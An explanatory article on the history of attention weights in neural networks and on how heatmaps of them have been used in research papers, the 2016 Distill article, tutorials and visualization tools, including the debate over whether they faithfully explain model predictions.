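# Attention heatmaps as teaching tools and as explanations of neural networks

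## What attention weights are and how they came to be drawn as heatmaps

Attention is a calculation that neural networks use to combine information from different parts of their input. A network that translates a sentence, for instance, represents each source word as a list of numbers (a vector). For each word of the translation, the network calculates a new set of proportions, called attention weights, and adds the vectors together in those proportions. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they are easy to draw as an attention map, which can be a grid of light and dark squares (a heatmap), shaded words, or lines of varying thickness between words.

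Researchers introduced attention to machine translation in 2014, and in 2017 it became the core of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. From the start, researchers published heatmaps of attention weights as signs that a network had learned something sensible. Teachers began using them too, and the best-known early example is a 2016 article in the online journal Distill. From 2019, researchers disputed whether the weights explain a model's predictions at all.

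### One vector for a whole sentence

A translation network first cuts text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and replaces each token with a vector. In 2014 most of these networks were recurrent, meaning that they processed the tokens in order and after each one updated another vector, the hidden state, which carried information from all the tokens so far. One recurrent network, the encoder, read the source sentence, and a second, the decoder, produced the translation word by word. The decoder received only a single vector of fixed size from the encoder. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used 8,000 numbers for this vector, whether the sentence had five words or fifty.

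The one-vector network translated long sentences poorly. Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014), put the start of the problem at about 20 words. Cho and colleagues suggested in *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (2014) that a network might have to "sacrifice" some of a sentence's topics to retain others. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio give the example of a sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients, based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital. The network began well but, near the end, produced French for "based on his state of health".

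Bahdanau and colleagues conjectured that the single vector caused the trouble with long sentences. Sutskever and colleagues had no difficulty with long sentences once they reversed the word order of the source sentence, which put its first words close to the first words of the translation. This raised their score on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations, from 25.9 to 30.6. There were therefore other ways around the problem, though attention is the one that lasted.

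### Scores, softmax and a weighted sum

Bahdanau and colleagues kept all of the encoder's hidden states, one per source token, and gave the decoder a new mixture of them for each word. Suppose the decoder is about to produce word $i$. Its own hidden state at that moment is $s_{i-1}$, and the encoder's hidden state for source token $j$ is $h_j$. A small network compares the two and returns a score:

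$$e_{ij} = v^\top \tanh(W s_{i-1} + U h_j)$$

Here $v$, $W$ and $U$ are parameters, numbers that training sets and that then stay fixed. A function by the name of softmax turns the scores into positive weights with a sum of 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}$$

The decoder then receives the weighted sum of the hidden states:

$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

For example, three source tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials of about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If, for simplicity, the vectors in the sum are the single numbers 3, 1 and 0, the output is 0.67 × 3 + 0.24 × 1 + 0.09 × 0, or about 2.24 using unrounded weights. A heatmap of this step would be one row of three squares, shaded for the three weights, and would not show the numbers being weighted or the output.

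The weights are relative. If the first score dropped from 2 to 0, the second token's weight would rise from 0.24 to 0.58, though nothing about the second token had changed. It also matters what $h_j$ is. The encoder of Bahdanau and colleagues ran over the sentence in both directions, so that each hidden state held information about the whole sentence, with an emphasis on the words around position $j$. A bright square in the column of a word therefore shows a large weight on a vector that sits at that word's position, and that vector contains a good deal besides the word. (The vocabulary does not help here: people often call a network's parameters its "weights" too. Attention weights are different, because the network recalculates them for every input.)

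The training data did not mark which French word corresponded to which English one. Training adjusted all the parameters together, with the sole aim of making correct translations more probable. On a test of 3,003 English sentences to be translated into French, the network with attention scored 26.75 BLEU, compared with 17.82 for the version that encoded each sentence as one vector. The attention network's translations did not get worse even for sentences of 50 words or more.

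### The word-alignment grid

To examine the new network, Bahdanau and colleagues printed its weights as four square plots, with the English source along one axis and the French output along the other. Each pixel was a shade of grey, from black for a weight of 0 to white for 1. Graves had already published a similar picture in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013), for a network that turns typed text into handwriting. A bright line across the picture showed how the pen's movements matched the letters. Graves's weights could only move forward along the text, but translation often requires taking words out of order.

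The jumps off the diagonal made the 2014 grids persuasive. Most of the bright squares lie on the diagonal, since English and French word order largely agree. At "European Economic Area" they run backwards, because the French is "zone économique européenne". In another grid, where "the man" becomes "l'homme", the row for "l'" has weight on both "the" and "man", and a translator needs the noun to choose among "le", "la", "les" and "l'". Bahdanau and colleagues concluded that the alignments "agree well with our intuition", and that the plots show which source positions were more important to the model for each word. They based both claims on four sentences, three of them drawn at random from test sentences of 10 to 20 words, and did not measure the agreement.

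It was natural to read the grids this way. In older phrase-based systems, according to the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), each target phrase came from one particular source phrase, so a map of corresponding words could count as an explanation of the translation. Attention has no such hard links and instead blends information from the source words.

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Koehn and Knowles ran a standard alignment program, fast-align, on the input and output of translation networks. They counted how often the largest attention weight fell on the source word that the program had picked. This happened between 72.5% and 78.0% of the time for five translation directions, but only 14.9% of the time for German to English. In the German–English example they printed, every bright square seems to be one position off, yet the translations were good. They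 knew of no intuitive explanation. The neighbouring hidden state may have contained what the decoder needed, since those vectors hold so much context, but nobody established that.

They also pointed out that perfect agreement might be the wrong thing to expect, because a network translating a verb may well use the verb's subject and object to determine its meaning. The tutorial *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) similarly concludes that attention captures some notion of alignment along with other linguistic information. Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, found that translation networks do learn interpretable alignments, but that other methods are needed to reveal them. For some systems, the alignments they recovered were better than those of fast-align. A grid that looks wrong therefore does not necessarily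 mean that the network has failed to learn which words correspond.

### Highlighted regions in photographs

The second famous set of pictures came from image captioning. Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, passed a photograph through an image-recognition network and took from it a 14 × 14 grid of vectors, 196 in all, each for one patch of the picture. A recurrent decoder then produced a caption. Before each word it calculated 196 attention weights and, in the "soft" version of the model, received the weighted sum of the vectors, just as in translation. (In a "hard" version it drew a single location at random, with the weights as probabilities.)

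Xu and colleagues drew the weights over a photograph by enlarging the 14 × 14 grid by a factor of sixteen and blurring it. The blur smoothed the edges of what would otherwise look like a coarse mosaic, leaving a soft white glow over a frisbee, a bird or a stop sign as the corresponding word came up. They noted that each vector draws on an area of the image that overlaps heavily with its neighbours', so the patches are less separate than they look. Training also affected the heatmaps, because it included a penalty that pushed the soft model to spread its weights evenly over the image in the course of a caption.

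Their claims went further than those of 2014. They wrote that the learned alignments correspond "very strongly" with human intuition and that the pictures make the captions more interpretable. They also printed mistakes, such as a caption about a woman holding a clock in her hand, and proposed that the highlighted region gives an intuition of why the network went wrong. This idea is attractive and close to a claim about causes, but they did not test it, for instance by covering the region and running the network again.

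In *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2016) tested how well attention maps agree with human intuition. They used photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the things a caption mentions, and added up the attention weight inside the right box. When they made the model produce the reference captions, the average was 0.38. Weights spread evenly over the whole image would have scored 0.32, because the boxes are large. For the model's own captions, where they could only count phrases that matched a reference caption, the average was 0.52, compared with 0.40 for an even spread. The maps therefore did better than an even spread, but by less than a page of well-chosen examples would suggest.

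Writers used the language of sight to describe these pictures. Xu and colleagues wrote about visualizing what the model "sees". Denny Britz, in KDnuggets' *Attention and Memory in Deep Learning and NLP*, described the weights as showing what the model is looking at while it generates a word. But Britz called "attention" somewhat of a misnomer, because a person saves effort by ignoring most of a scene, whereas the network computes a score for every position before it weights any of them. A 50-word sentence with a 50-word translation requires 2,500 scores. Britz thought this was more like retrieving a blend of everything in memory.

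### Attention in the transformer

In these early models, attention was one step in an otherwise recurrent network, and each output word had one row of weights. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrence. Its transformer uses attention within a sentence as well as between two sentences, so each token's vector takes in information from the others directly.

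The calculation is the same one with the roles split up. In the 2014 network the hidden state $h_j$ did two jobs, since the network both compared it with the decoder's state and added it into the sum. A transformer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, it takes the dot product of $i$'s query with every token's key, turns the resulting scores into weights with softmax, and sums the values with those weights. For all tokens at once:

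$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The number $d_k$ is the length of a key, 64 in the original model, so each dot product is divided by $\sqrt{64} = 8$. This keeps large dot products from pushing softmax to extremes, where training slows down. Dot products of 16, 8 and 0 would become the scores 2, 1 and 0 from the example above and give the same weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

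An attention head is one such calculation, with its own three matrices. The 2017 model ran sets of eight heads side by side, joined each set's outputs end to end and mixed them by multiplying the result by another learned matrix. It had six encoder layers, each with one set of heads, and six decoder layers, each with two. In each decoder layer, one set worked on the translation so far, with a mask that gave every later position a weight of zero, and the other worked on the source sentence. These 18 sets of eight heads produced 144 grids of weights for a single sentence pair, compared with one in the 2014 network.

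Much of a transformer also lies outside attention. A residual connection around every attention step adds the token's old vector to the step's output, so the token's information travels upward whatever the attention weights are. After attention, each layer has a feed-forward network (often called an MLP) that expands each token's vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and shrinks the result back to 512. It processes each position separately, so it has no attention weights and does not appear in any attention map. Going by those dimensions, an encoder layer has about 2.1 million parameters in its feed-forward network and about 1 million in its attention.

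Vaswani and colleagues also drew attention weights, using coloured lines between words instead of grey squares. In one picture, several heads in the fifth of six encoder layers link "making" to the distant words that complete the phrase "making … more difficult". In another, two heads have sharply concentrated weights for the word "its", and the caption describes them as "apparently involved" in working out what a pronoun refers to. Their wording was more careful than that of 2015, saying that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models" as a side benefit.

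### Faithful and plausible explanations

Nearly all of this early work used agreement with human intuition as its standard, which is an odd way to judge an explanation of a machine. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that researchers had often mixed up. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output.

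Jacovi and Goldberg use an invented system that highlights words in a text to show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful to how the system reached its answer. The system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though the highlighted words played no part in producing those answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human judgement nor users' success can establish faithfulness. They consider it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness when the stakes are high, as when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

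On these definitions, comparing attention weights with Liu and colleagues' human boxes measures plausibility. Comparing them with the output of fast-align, which independently estimates which words should correspond, more or less does too. Liu and colleagues also trained a captioning model to put its weights inside the human boxes, and its score on the reference captions rose from 0.38 to 0.43. The captions improved too, but when a model has been trained to produce maps that look right to people, those maps are weak evidence of what it relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others, which can be tested by erasing the supposedly important words and seeing whether the output changes. They expect no method to pass every test, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so they prefer to ask how faithful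 a method is, and for which models and inputs.

Whether an attention map is faithful also depends on what one uses it to explain. The map for the word "its" can be used to answer three different questions. One is how the calculation ran, and for that the map is exact, because the lines show the weights by which the head multiplied the values.

Someone else may want to know which input words caused a particular word of the translation. The answer depends on the whole path from input to output, through every head, residual connection and feed-forward network. People usually estimate it with feature-importance scores, which they compute by deleting a token or from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a token's vector changes. The debate in 2019 was about this question. Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that anyone asking it should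 use these scores instead of attention weights, because the weights describe a single point in the computation, where the vectors may already have mixed in information from other tokens. They admit that the scores have faults too. For example, a sentence with a word missing may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone.

A third person may want to know what this one head does, and whether it generally links pronouns to their nouns. Bastings and Filippova consider that a good research aim. Answering the question takes many sentences with pronouns, since one is not enough however sharp the lines are. It also takes some way of finding out what the model gets wrong when the head is removed.

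## How the 2016 Distill article taught attention

*Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks* explained four ways of extending a recurrent network. Chris Olah and Shan Carter, both of Google Brain, an AI research group, published it on 8 September 2016, the year before the transformer was introduced. Distill lists it as "A visual overview of neural attention", but only one of the four extensions is attention between an encoder and a decoder, the calculation behind the 2014 heatmaps. The others are an external memory, a variable number of steps per input, and the ability to build small programs. Their main point is that all four extensions depend on the same trick.

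### Taking every option to some extent

Networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error. This is difficult when a network has to choose a single option. If it picks slot 3 of a memory, a slightly different parameter will usually still lead to slot 3, so the output stays the same and provides no information that slot 4 would have been better. Olah and Carter describe the same solution in all four cases: take every option to some extent and average the results. A small change in the proportions then makes a small change in the output.

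Their last case, the Neural Programmer, is the easiest to work through by hand. It answers questions about tables by building a program one operation at a time, but Olah and Carter first explain a simpler version that does arithmetic. A recurrent network (the controller) gives each possible operation a probability, and the system runs all the operations and averages their results. Suppose the inputs are 2 and 3, and the controller gives addition 0.7 and multiplication 0.3. The output is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 6, or 5.3. If the right answer is 5, raising the probability of addition to 0.8 brings the output to 5.2, which is closer. Training can therefore find the right operation from the answer alone, without ever having an example of a correct program. (The version for tables is messier. Some of its operations return a selection of columns and others a selection of cells, for instance, and the system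 only averages results of the same type.)

A Neural Turing Machine is a recurrent network with a memory, which is simply an array of vectors. To read, the network takes a weighted sum of all of them. Writing is less obvious, because it too happens everywhere at once. If $m_i$ is the content of location $i$, $w_i$ its attention weight and $v$ the new value to write, then

$$m_i^{\text{new}} = (1 - w_i)\, m_i + w_i\, v$$

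If two locations both hold 10 and the network writes a 0 to them with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the first drops to 1 and the second to 9. The network has mostly overwritten the first and slightly changed the second.

The network computes the weights in several stages. It produces a query, scores every location for its similarity to the query, and turns the scores into weights with softmax. It then blends these with the weights from the previous step, shifts the result along the memory, and sharpens it. Because the shift is relative to the last position, the network can loop through a stored sequence in order.

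Adaptive computation time applies attention to the number of steps a network runs. An ordinary recurrent network does the same amount of work on every input, and Olah and Carter think it should do more on the hard ones. After each step, a small unit produces a halting weight. When the sum of these weights is within a small threshold of 1, the network stops and adds the remainder to the last step's weight. For example, with halting weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.195 and a threshold of 0.01, the network stops after three steps because only 0.005 remains. The output is the average of the three states, weighted 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Training also adds a penalty for using many steps, called the "ponder cost". Olah and Carter note that this case fits the general idea a little loosely, because the network never runs the steps after it stops.

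The remaining case is attention between two networks, or an "attentional interface". Olah and Carter's calculation differs slightly from the one Bahdanau and colleagues used in 2014. The second network produces a query and takes its dot product with each item from the first, instead of using a small network to compare the two. Their readers therefore already knew about queries, dot products and softmax, a good part of what they would need for the transformer, but not about separate keys and values.

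I think this is the best part of the article as teaching, since it gives a reason for the weights to exist at all.

A network has attention weights because training requires proportions that can be adjusted a little at a time. This gives no grounds to expect that people can interpret the weights as the network's reasons.

Olah and Carter contrast attention with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries one path and learns from the result. Attention, they write, "takes every direction at a fork, and then merges the paths back together." They call the amount of computation this requires a major weakness. Doubling the size of the memory doubles the computation for every read, and it is hard to skip irrelevant locations because the network has to read a location to determine whether it is relevant.

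### The figures

Distill's editors wanted diagrams that respond to the reader, and they chose a Neural Turing Machine to promote the idea. On the journal's front page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, readers can hover over a diagram to see the machine shift its attention over old memory values and create new ones. Interaction suits this step well because readers can see the weights, the old contents and the new contents together and watch one change with another, whereas most attention maps show only the weights.

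The diagram of how the machine sets its weights also shows more than a heatmap would. It presents the stages of the calculation in order, ending with the weights, and uses colour to show similarity to the query, with blue for high similarity and pink for high dissimilarity.

Another figure plots memory location against time, marking writes and reads separately, as a network stores a sequence and repeats it back several times. Olah and Carter introduce it by saying that we can watch where such networks read and write, "to better understand what they're doing". The claim is reasonable for this task, because we know what the network has to do, and looping through a stored sequence should appear as repeated passes over the same locations. But the plot doesn't show what is stored at those locations, or the information that the recurrent network carries in its own hidden state.

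For translation, Olah and Carter redrew one of the 2014 grids as two rows of network cells. Each cell of network A is labeled with an English word, such as "the" or "agreement", and each cell of network B with a French one. This layout is easier to follow than a grid because the reader sees two sentences side by side and can go from "zone" to "Area" without looking up a row and a column. It shows the same attention weights as the grid and leaves out the same things. It also makes it easy to conclude that network B gets the word "Area" from network A, when it actually gets a vector from the cell labeled "Area".

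The speech figure has the same two networks, with audio going into one and the letters of "how much would a woodchuck chuck" coming out of the other. A reader will probably conclude that the network finds the stretch of sound for each letter. This sentence makes that hard because "would" sounds like "wood" and "chuck" occurs twice, so the sound alone is not enough to identify the right stretch. For image captions, Olah and Carter reprint a figure from Xu and colleagues. Olah and Carter's text is more exact than the figure. They write that the decoder focuses on the image network's "interpretation" of the relevant parts of the image, while the figure shows highlights on the photograph itself.

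### "Information about each word"

Olah and Carter begin the part on attentional interfaces with examples of human attention. A translator pays special attention to the word she is translating, someone transcribing a recording listens to the segment she is writing down, and someone describing a room glances at the objects in it. They then say that neural networks can achieve "this same behavior". Britz had been more cautious in his tutorial on attention and memory, calling attention mechanisms only "(very) loosely" based on human visual attention. Olah and Carter soon correct the impression that the behavior is the same, writing that the network focuses everywhere to different extents.

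The article also does not correct the impression that each encoder vector holds information about only one word. It explains that an older translation network had to compress the whole input into one vector, whereas attention lets the encoder "pass along information about each word it sees". This is true but incomplete, because the vector at the position of "Area", like every hidden state in such an encoder, also holds information about other words.

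A toy version with single numbers shows how much this can matter. Let each hidden state be half the previous one plus the number for the current word, and let "European", "Economic" and "Area" have the numbers 4, 2 and 1. Starting from zero, the hidden states are:

- "European": 4
- "Economic": 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4
- "Area": 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3

The final 3 consists of 1 from "European" (halved twice), 1 from "Economic" (halved once) and 1 from "Area". If the decoder now puts all its attention on the third position, the map will show a single link to "Area", though two thirds of what the decoder receives came from the other two words. Real networks use long vectors and a more complicated update, and nobody can divide their hidden states so neatly.

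The translator comparison makes it harder to notice that the network can get information about both "European" and "Area" from one position. A translator looking at the printed word "Area" sees only that word, so she has to remember "European" or look back at it.

A careful reader could have worked this out from the article. Olah and Carter write that the encoder's last vector in the older design sums up the whole sentence, so the vector before it must sum up everything except the last word. But they never draw that conclusion, and the labels under the cells suggest otherwise.

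The 2016 Distill article does not deserve blame for the later claims about explanation. It never states that attention weights explain a network's predictions, and its remark about understanding what a network is doing concerns a memory task with a known solution. Seven months later, Mohandas (2017) went further in *Interpretability via attentional and memory-based interfaces, using TensorFlow*, telling developers that attention mechanisms "can offer transparency and interpretability to our complex models".

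### The forecast and what followed

Olah and Carter guessed that augmented recurrent networks would have "an important role to play" in the coming years. They were right about attention, which they called extremely general and increasingly widespread, but mostly wrong about recurrent networks. Vaswani and colleagues kept attention but dropped recurrence the next year.

The other three extensions had mixed success. Olah and Carter list five open-source versions of the Neural Turing Machine, but a stable implementation still merited a conference paper two years later, *Implementing Neural Turing Machines* (Collier and Beel, 2018). Adaptive computation time outlasted the networks it came from because it was reused in the Universal Transformer, a transformer variant. The goal of the Neural Programmer, to combine neural networks with ordinary programming, has fared rather well. Today's language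 models write and run code, but they generally do so one command at a time, without averaging over every possible operation.

Olah and Carter worried about how much computation attention requires, and that problem got worse. In a standard transformer, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of attention scores.

### Use in courses

Teachers quickly began using the article. In December 2016, Lanchantin cited it in the slides *Papers Related to Memory & Attention* when presenting the 2014 translation network. Korbinian Riedhammer based a lecture on it. In the slides, *Attention and Augmented Neural Networks*, Riedhammer repeats the comparison with human translators and transcribers but states the general principle more plainly than the article does: replace a discrete selection with a continuous one, and "select all with different weight".

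In 2018, Stanford's *Schedule and Syllabus* for a course on language processing listed a "Guide to attention and other RNN augmentations" (RNN means recurrent neural network) as suggested reading for the lecture on translation and attention. This guide is very probably the Distill article. The lecture on transformers came a week later. *Reading Assignment* (2018), from an introductory deep learning course, pairs the article with Britz's tutorial, so those students also had the warning about human attention. The notes for a machine learning course at Northeastern University include a copy of the article in which the diagrams are not interactive.

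These records show that teachers assigned the article, but not what students understood from it. Its place in the reading lists changed. In 2021, *Reading Assignment* from OVGU AI Lab, at the university in Magdeburg, listed it as an overview of attention, together with a blog post by Lilian Weng. The lab was still assigning it in 2025, but referred students to Jay Alammar's *The Illustrated Transformer* for a detailed visual explanation of transformers.

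## How articles, videos and browser tools show attention in transformers

The 2017 transformer produces 144 attention grids for a sentence pair, too many to learn much from in one picture. People who teach transformers have therefore picked out a few heads, averaged many heads into one, or made up a head with a neat pattern. Readers of the best-known example, a sentence about a tired animal, can form quite different ideas of attention depending on how many heads they see.

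### The 2017 pictures and the Tensor2Tensor viewer

Vaswani and colleagues ended their paper with three pages of attention pictures. The weights come from a trained translation model, but every picture shows the same encoder layer, so readers see at most eight of the 144 heads. Besides the pictures for "making" and "its", one shows two heads whose lines seem to follow the structure of the sentence. The paper gives no reason for choosing these sentences and heads. Vaswani and colleagues nevertheless write that individual heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks", which is a bolder claim than the one in their caption about pronouns.

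Counting how often attention picks the right word across many sentences gives better evidence than choosing one example. *Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation Learns Anaphora Resolution* (2018) examines a translation model that reads a second sentence for context. People marked which noun in the context an "it" referred to. Where they found one, the model's attention picked the same noun 72% of the time. For the pronoun "you", attention agreed with an automatic pronoun-resolution program in 67% of cases, but always picking the first noun would have agreed in 63%. A sharp line from "you" to the right noun might therefore reflect little more than a preference for the first noun, which a single picture could not reveal.

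Llion Jones, one of the paper's eight authors, worked on its visualizations and built a viewer that Google released with Tensor2Tensor, its code library for transformers. The viewer shows the sentence twice, in two columns, and draws lines between them. It gives each head its own color and overlays the heads of a layer. A reader can load a trained model in a notebook and switch heads on and off. This was an improvement on the printed pictures because readers could choose their own sentences.

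### The "it" sentence with one, two and eight heads

*The Illustrated Transformer* (Alammar, 2018) used the Tensor2Tensor viewer for an example that other teachers still repeat. The example concerns what "it" refers to in the sentence "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired".

In the first picture, one head's lines run from "it" to "The animal". According to the caption, part of the attention mechanism was focusing on these words and "baked a part of its representation into the encoding of 'it'". Despite the qualifier "part", the picture looks like the model's answer because it follows a question about whether "it" means the animal or the street. Many readers will conclude that the transformer has resolved the pronoun, and that attention is for resolving such references.

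Later, the article shows the same word with two heads. One still has most of its weight on "the animal", while the other has most of its weight on "tired". Since "it" does not refer to "tired", the second head doesn't fit the simple explanation that attention links a pronoun to what it refers to. The head may collect a description of whatever "it" is, or it may use "tired" to rule out the street, because streets don't get tired. It might also just link pronouns to adjectives. The lines would look the same in all three cases.

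The third picture adds all the heads in the layer, and *The Illustrated Transformer* acknowledges that "things can be harder to interpret". Unfortunately, the article then moves on to word order, although this picture is the most complete of the three. All eight heads contribute to the new vector for "it", so the confusing mix of lines reflects how the layer works. Even this picture covers only 8 of the 144 heads. People probably remember the first picture, because it is the clearest and comes with a story.

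The example also depends on the kind of transformer. A translation encoder reads the whole sentence at once, so "it" can have a large weight on "tired", three words later. In GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and in other models that generate text from left to right, a token can only attend to itself and to earlier tokens, so the weight from "it" to "tired" would be zero in every head. When such a model processes "it", the sentence might still end in "too wide", so any link to "animal" at that point is at best a good guess. The model can only use the word "tired" when it processes that token or later ones. Most readers now want to understand this kind of model, and it cannot produce the two-head picture.

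*The Illustrated Transformer* explains the transformer much better than its most famous picture does. It calculates attention step by step for a short example, multiplying each value by its weight and adding up the results. It also explains that a feed-forward network then processes each position separately, and mentions the residual connections. Alammar says he tries to "oversimplify things a bit". Six of the 2017 paper's eight authors gave feedback on earlier versions.

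The article's statement that a word will "clearly" have the highest weight on itself is still wrong. Queries and keys come from different matrices, so nothing in the calculation guarantees this, and the article's own picture of "it" and "animal" is a counterexample.

According to its header, *The Illustrated Transformer* has featured in courses at Stanford, Harvard, MIT, Princeton and elsewhere, and an updated copy adds that it has become a book chapter. Newer teaching pages often keep the article's example sentence but leave out its second and third pictures. Physea Labs, on a wiki page updated in June 2026, prints the sentence with a single link from "it" to "animal", labeled "strongest attention". The page credits the example to the transformer's authors, though the pictures in their paper use other sentences. *Transformers / Attention*, an interactive page, uses a sentence about a cat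 instead. Readers can tap any word to make it the query, which shows nicely that each token has its own set of weights. But according to the text, the cat's value "dominates what 'it' becomes", which doesn't account for other heads or the residual connection.

### Tools for exploring trained models

Vig (2019), in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, extended Jones's viewer to GPT-2 and to BERT, a language model from Google that reads text in both directions. The extended tool, BertViz, computes real attention weights for any sentence the user types. Its head view resembles Jones's design. Its model view is a table of thumbnails with one row per layer and one column per head, so users can see at a glance how much the heads differ. The larger version of BERT has 24 layers of 16 heads, which produce 384 attention patterns for each input.

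The neuron view shows how the weights are calculated. For a chosen token, it displays the query and every key as strips of colored cells, then the products of matching cells, their sum (the dot product) and the weight. Vig used it on a GPT-2 head whose weights decrease with distance between tokens. The query vectors were nearly identical for every token except the first, so the weights seemed to depend very little on the words. A few cells appeared to produce most of the decrease, whereas a heatmap would have shown only the decrease itself.

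Vig's most striking example is about bias. GPT-2 continued the text "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She" as if "She" were the nurse. When the text ended with "He" instead, the continuation treated "He" as the doctor. In one attention head, "She" attends strongly to "nurse", while "He" attends more to "doctor". The two prompts differ only in the pronoun, so comparing them is more informative than looking at a single sentence. Vig presents the head as a possible source of the bias, but did not change its weights to see whether the continuation would change. Other heads may have mattered more.

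BertViz does not show values or MLP layers, and Vig left the value vectors to future work. The 2019 paper warns that attention may have limited value in explaining individual predictions. The tool's documentation page, *BertViz*, repeats the warning in a section headed "Attention as 'explanation'?". It suggests that users who want to know how the input affected a prediction try saliency methods, which other tools provide.

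*exBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2019) similarly warns that people misread attention patterns when they don't know what the vectors at the other end of the lines contain. The tool therefore lets users take the vector at some position, or the output of some heads, and search an annotated book, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, for the 50 most similar cases. If most of the matches are verbs, the vector probably contains information about verbs. A head's output is a weighted sum of values, so searching with it takes the values into account indirectly.

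Hoover and colleagues blanked out "escape" in the sentence "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city". At layer 5, a search using the output of all twelve heads found many verbs with a direct object, as "escape" has here in "din". They then looked for the head responsible but could not find one. They selected the six heads with the most attention on "din", a sensible choice based on the attention lines, but together these heads mostly matched objects of prepositions. A combination of two heads, 6 and 9, came closer, though it also picked up words such as "the". This is only one sentence, but it shows that the heads with the most promising lines can be the wrong ones.

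*AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) deals with the problem of choosing sentences by drawing 200 at random from each dataset. It plots all 144 heads in each of BERT, GPT-2 and an image transformer. Each head has a scatterplot in which every token appears as two dots, one for its query and one for its key. A query dot and a key dot that lie close together should have a high attention score.

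For this to work, the queries and keys have to occupy the same region, and often they don't. Yeh and colleagues solve this by adding the same vector $v$ to every key:

$$q \cdot (k_j + v) = q \cdot k_j + q \cdot v$$

The extra term $q \cdot v$ is the same for every key, and adding a constant to all scores doesn't change the softmax weights. Scores of 7, 6 and 5, for example, give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. The dots can therefore move without changing the model's attention. After this shift and a similar adjustment of scale, the correlation between distance and dot product averaged −0.94 for BERT and −0.79 for GPT-2, so closeness is a good guide to the score in BERT and a less reliable one in GPT-2.

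Patterns across many sentences show up as shapes. Heads that attend to the next word, for example, often form spirals because a token's position determines where its dots lie. The tool loads precomputed data and in its single-head view draws only the two largest weights for each token, so a token that attends equally to twenty others would appear to attend to only two. Yeh and colleagues don't show the value vectors, and they describe the information that flows between tokens as an area for further work.

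Users of AttentionViz can also hide certain tokens, such as the first token in GPT-2, and the tool then rescales the remaining weights. If a token's attention weights are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, hiding the first changes the others to 0.75 and 0.25, and a faint line becomes a strong one. This makes the pattern among the remaining tokens easier to see, but it obscures that most of the attention went to the hidden token.

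*Visualization is all you need*, a 2021 interactive article by Ribalta and Vázquez, uses weights from a trained English-to-French transformer. The end-of-sentence token originally had the highest weights and dominated the heatmap, so they deleted it to let users focus on "the interesting tokens". They also averaged the heads, because they thought that plotting them separately gave little insight. If one head gives "animal" 0.8 and "tired" 0.1, and another does the reverse, the average is 0.45 for each, though neither head has those weights. They used an animation to explain multiple heads, which seems reasonable, but their heatmap looks like the output of a single head that divides its weight among several tokens.

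### Examples invented for teaching

Real heads often have messy attention patterns, so some teachers invent a head instead. The most popular example is Grant Sanderson's April 2024 video on attention for 3Blue1Brown, his YouTube channel of animated mathematics explanations. Simon Willison, in the link-blog entry *11th April 2024* (2024), called the video "by far the clearest explanation I've seen of the topic anywhere".

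Sanderson uses the sentence "A fluffy blue creature roamed the verdant forest" and imagines a head in which adjectives update the nouns they describe. "Fluffy" and "blue" change the vector for "creature", and "verdant" changes the one for "forest". *Attention in Transformers, Step-by-Step*, a course page that follows the lesson, calls this a "toy intuition". The example starts with one head and adds the others later. I don't object to the invented head, because the example is meant to show what queries, keys and values could do, and a real head might have made that harder to see. But viewers may then expect to find the adjective head when they open BertViz.

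According to *Transformer Attention Mechanism Explained* (2026), a set of notes on the video, it ends by pointing out that attention accounts for only about a third of the parameters of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, or around 58 billion. Most of the rest are in the MLPs. Attention's share is about the same in an encoder layer of the 2017 transformer.

Giles Thomas gives the plainest warning in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 13* (2025), saying that whatever real heads learn will "probably be weird and alien" and have nothing to do with grammar as people understand it. Thomas then asks readers to pretend otherwise and describes a head that matches "the" with "cat" in "the fat cat sat on the mat". "Weird and alien" may go a little too far, since some real heads follow recognizable patterns, but readers at least know the example is made up.

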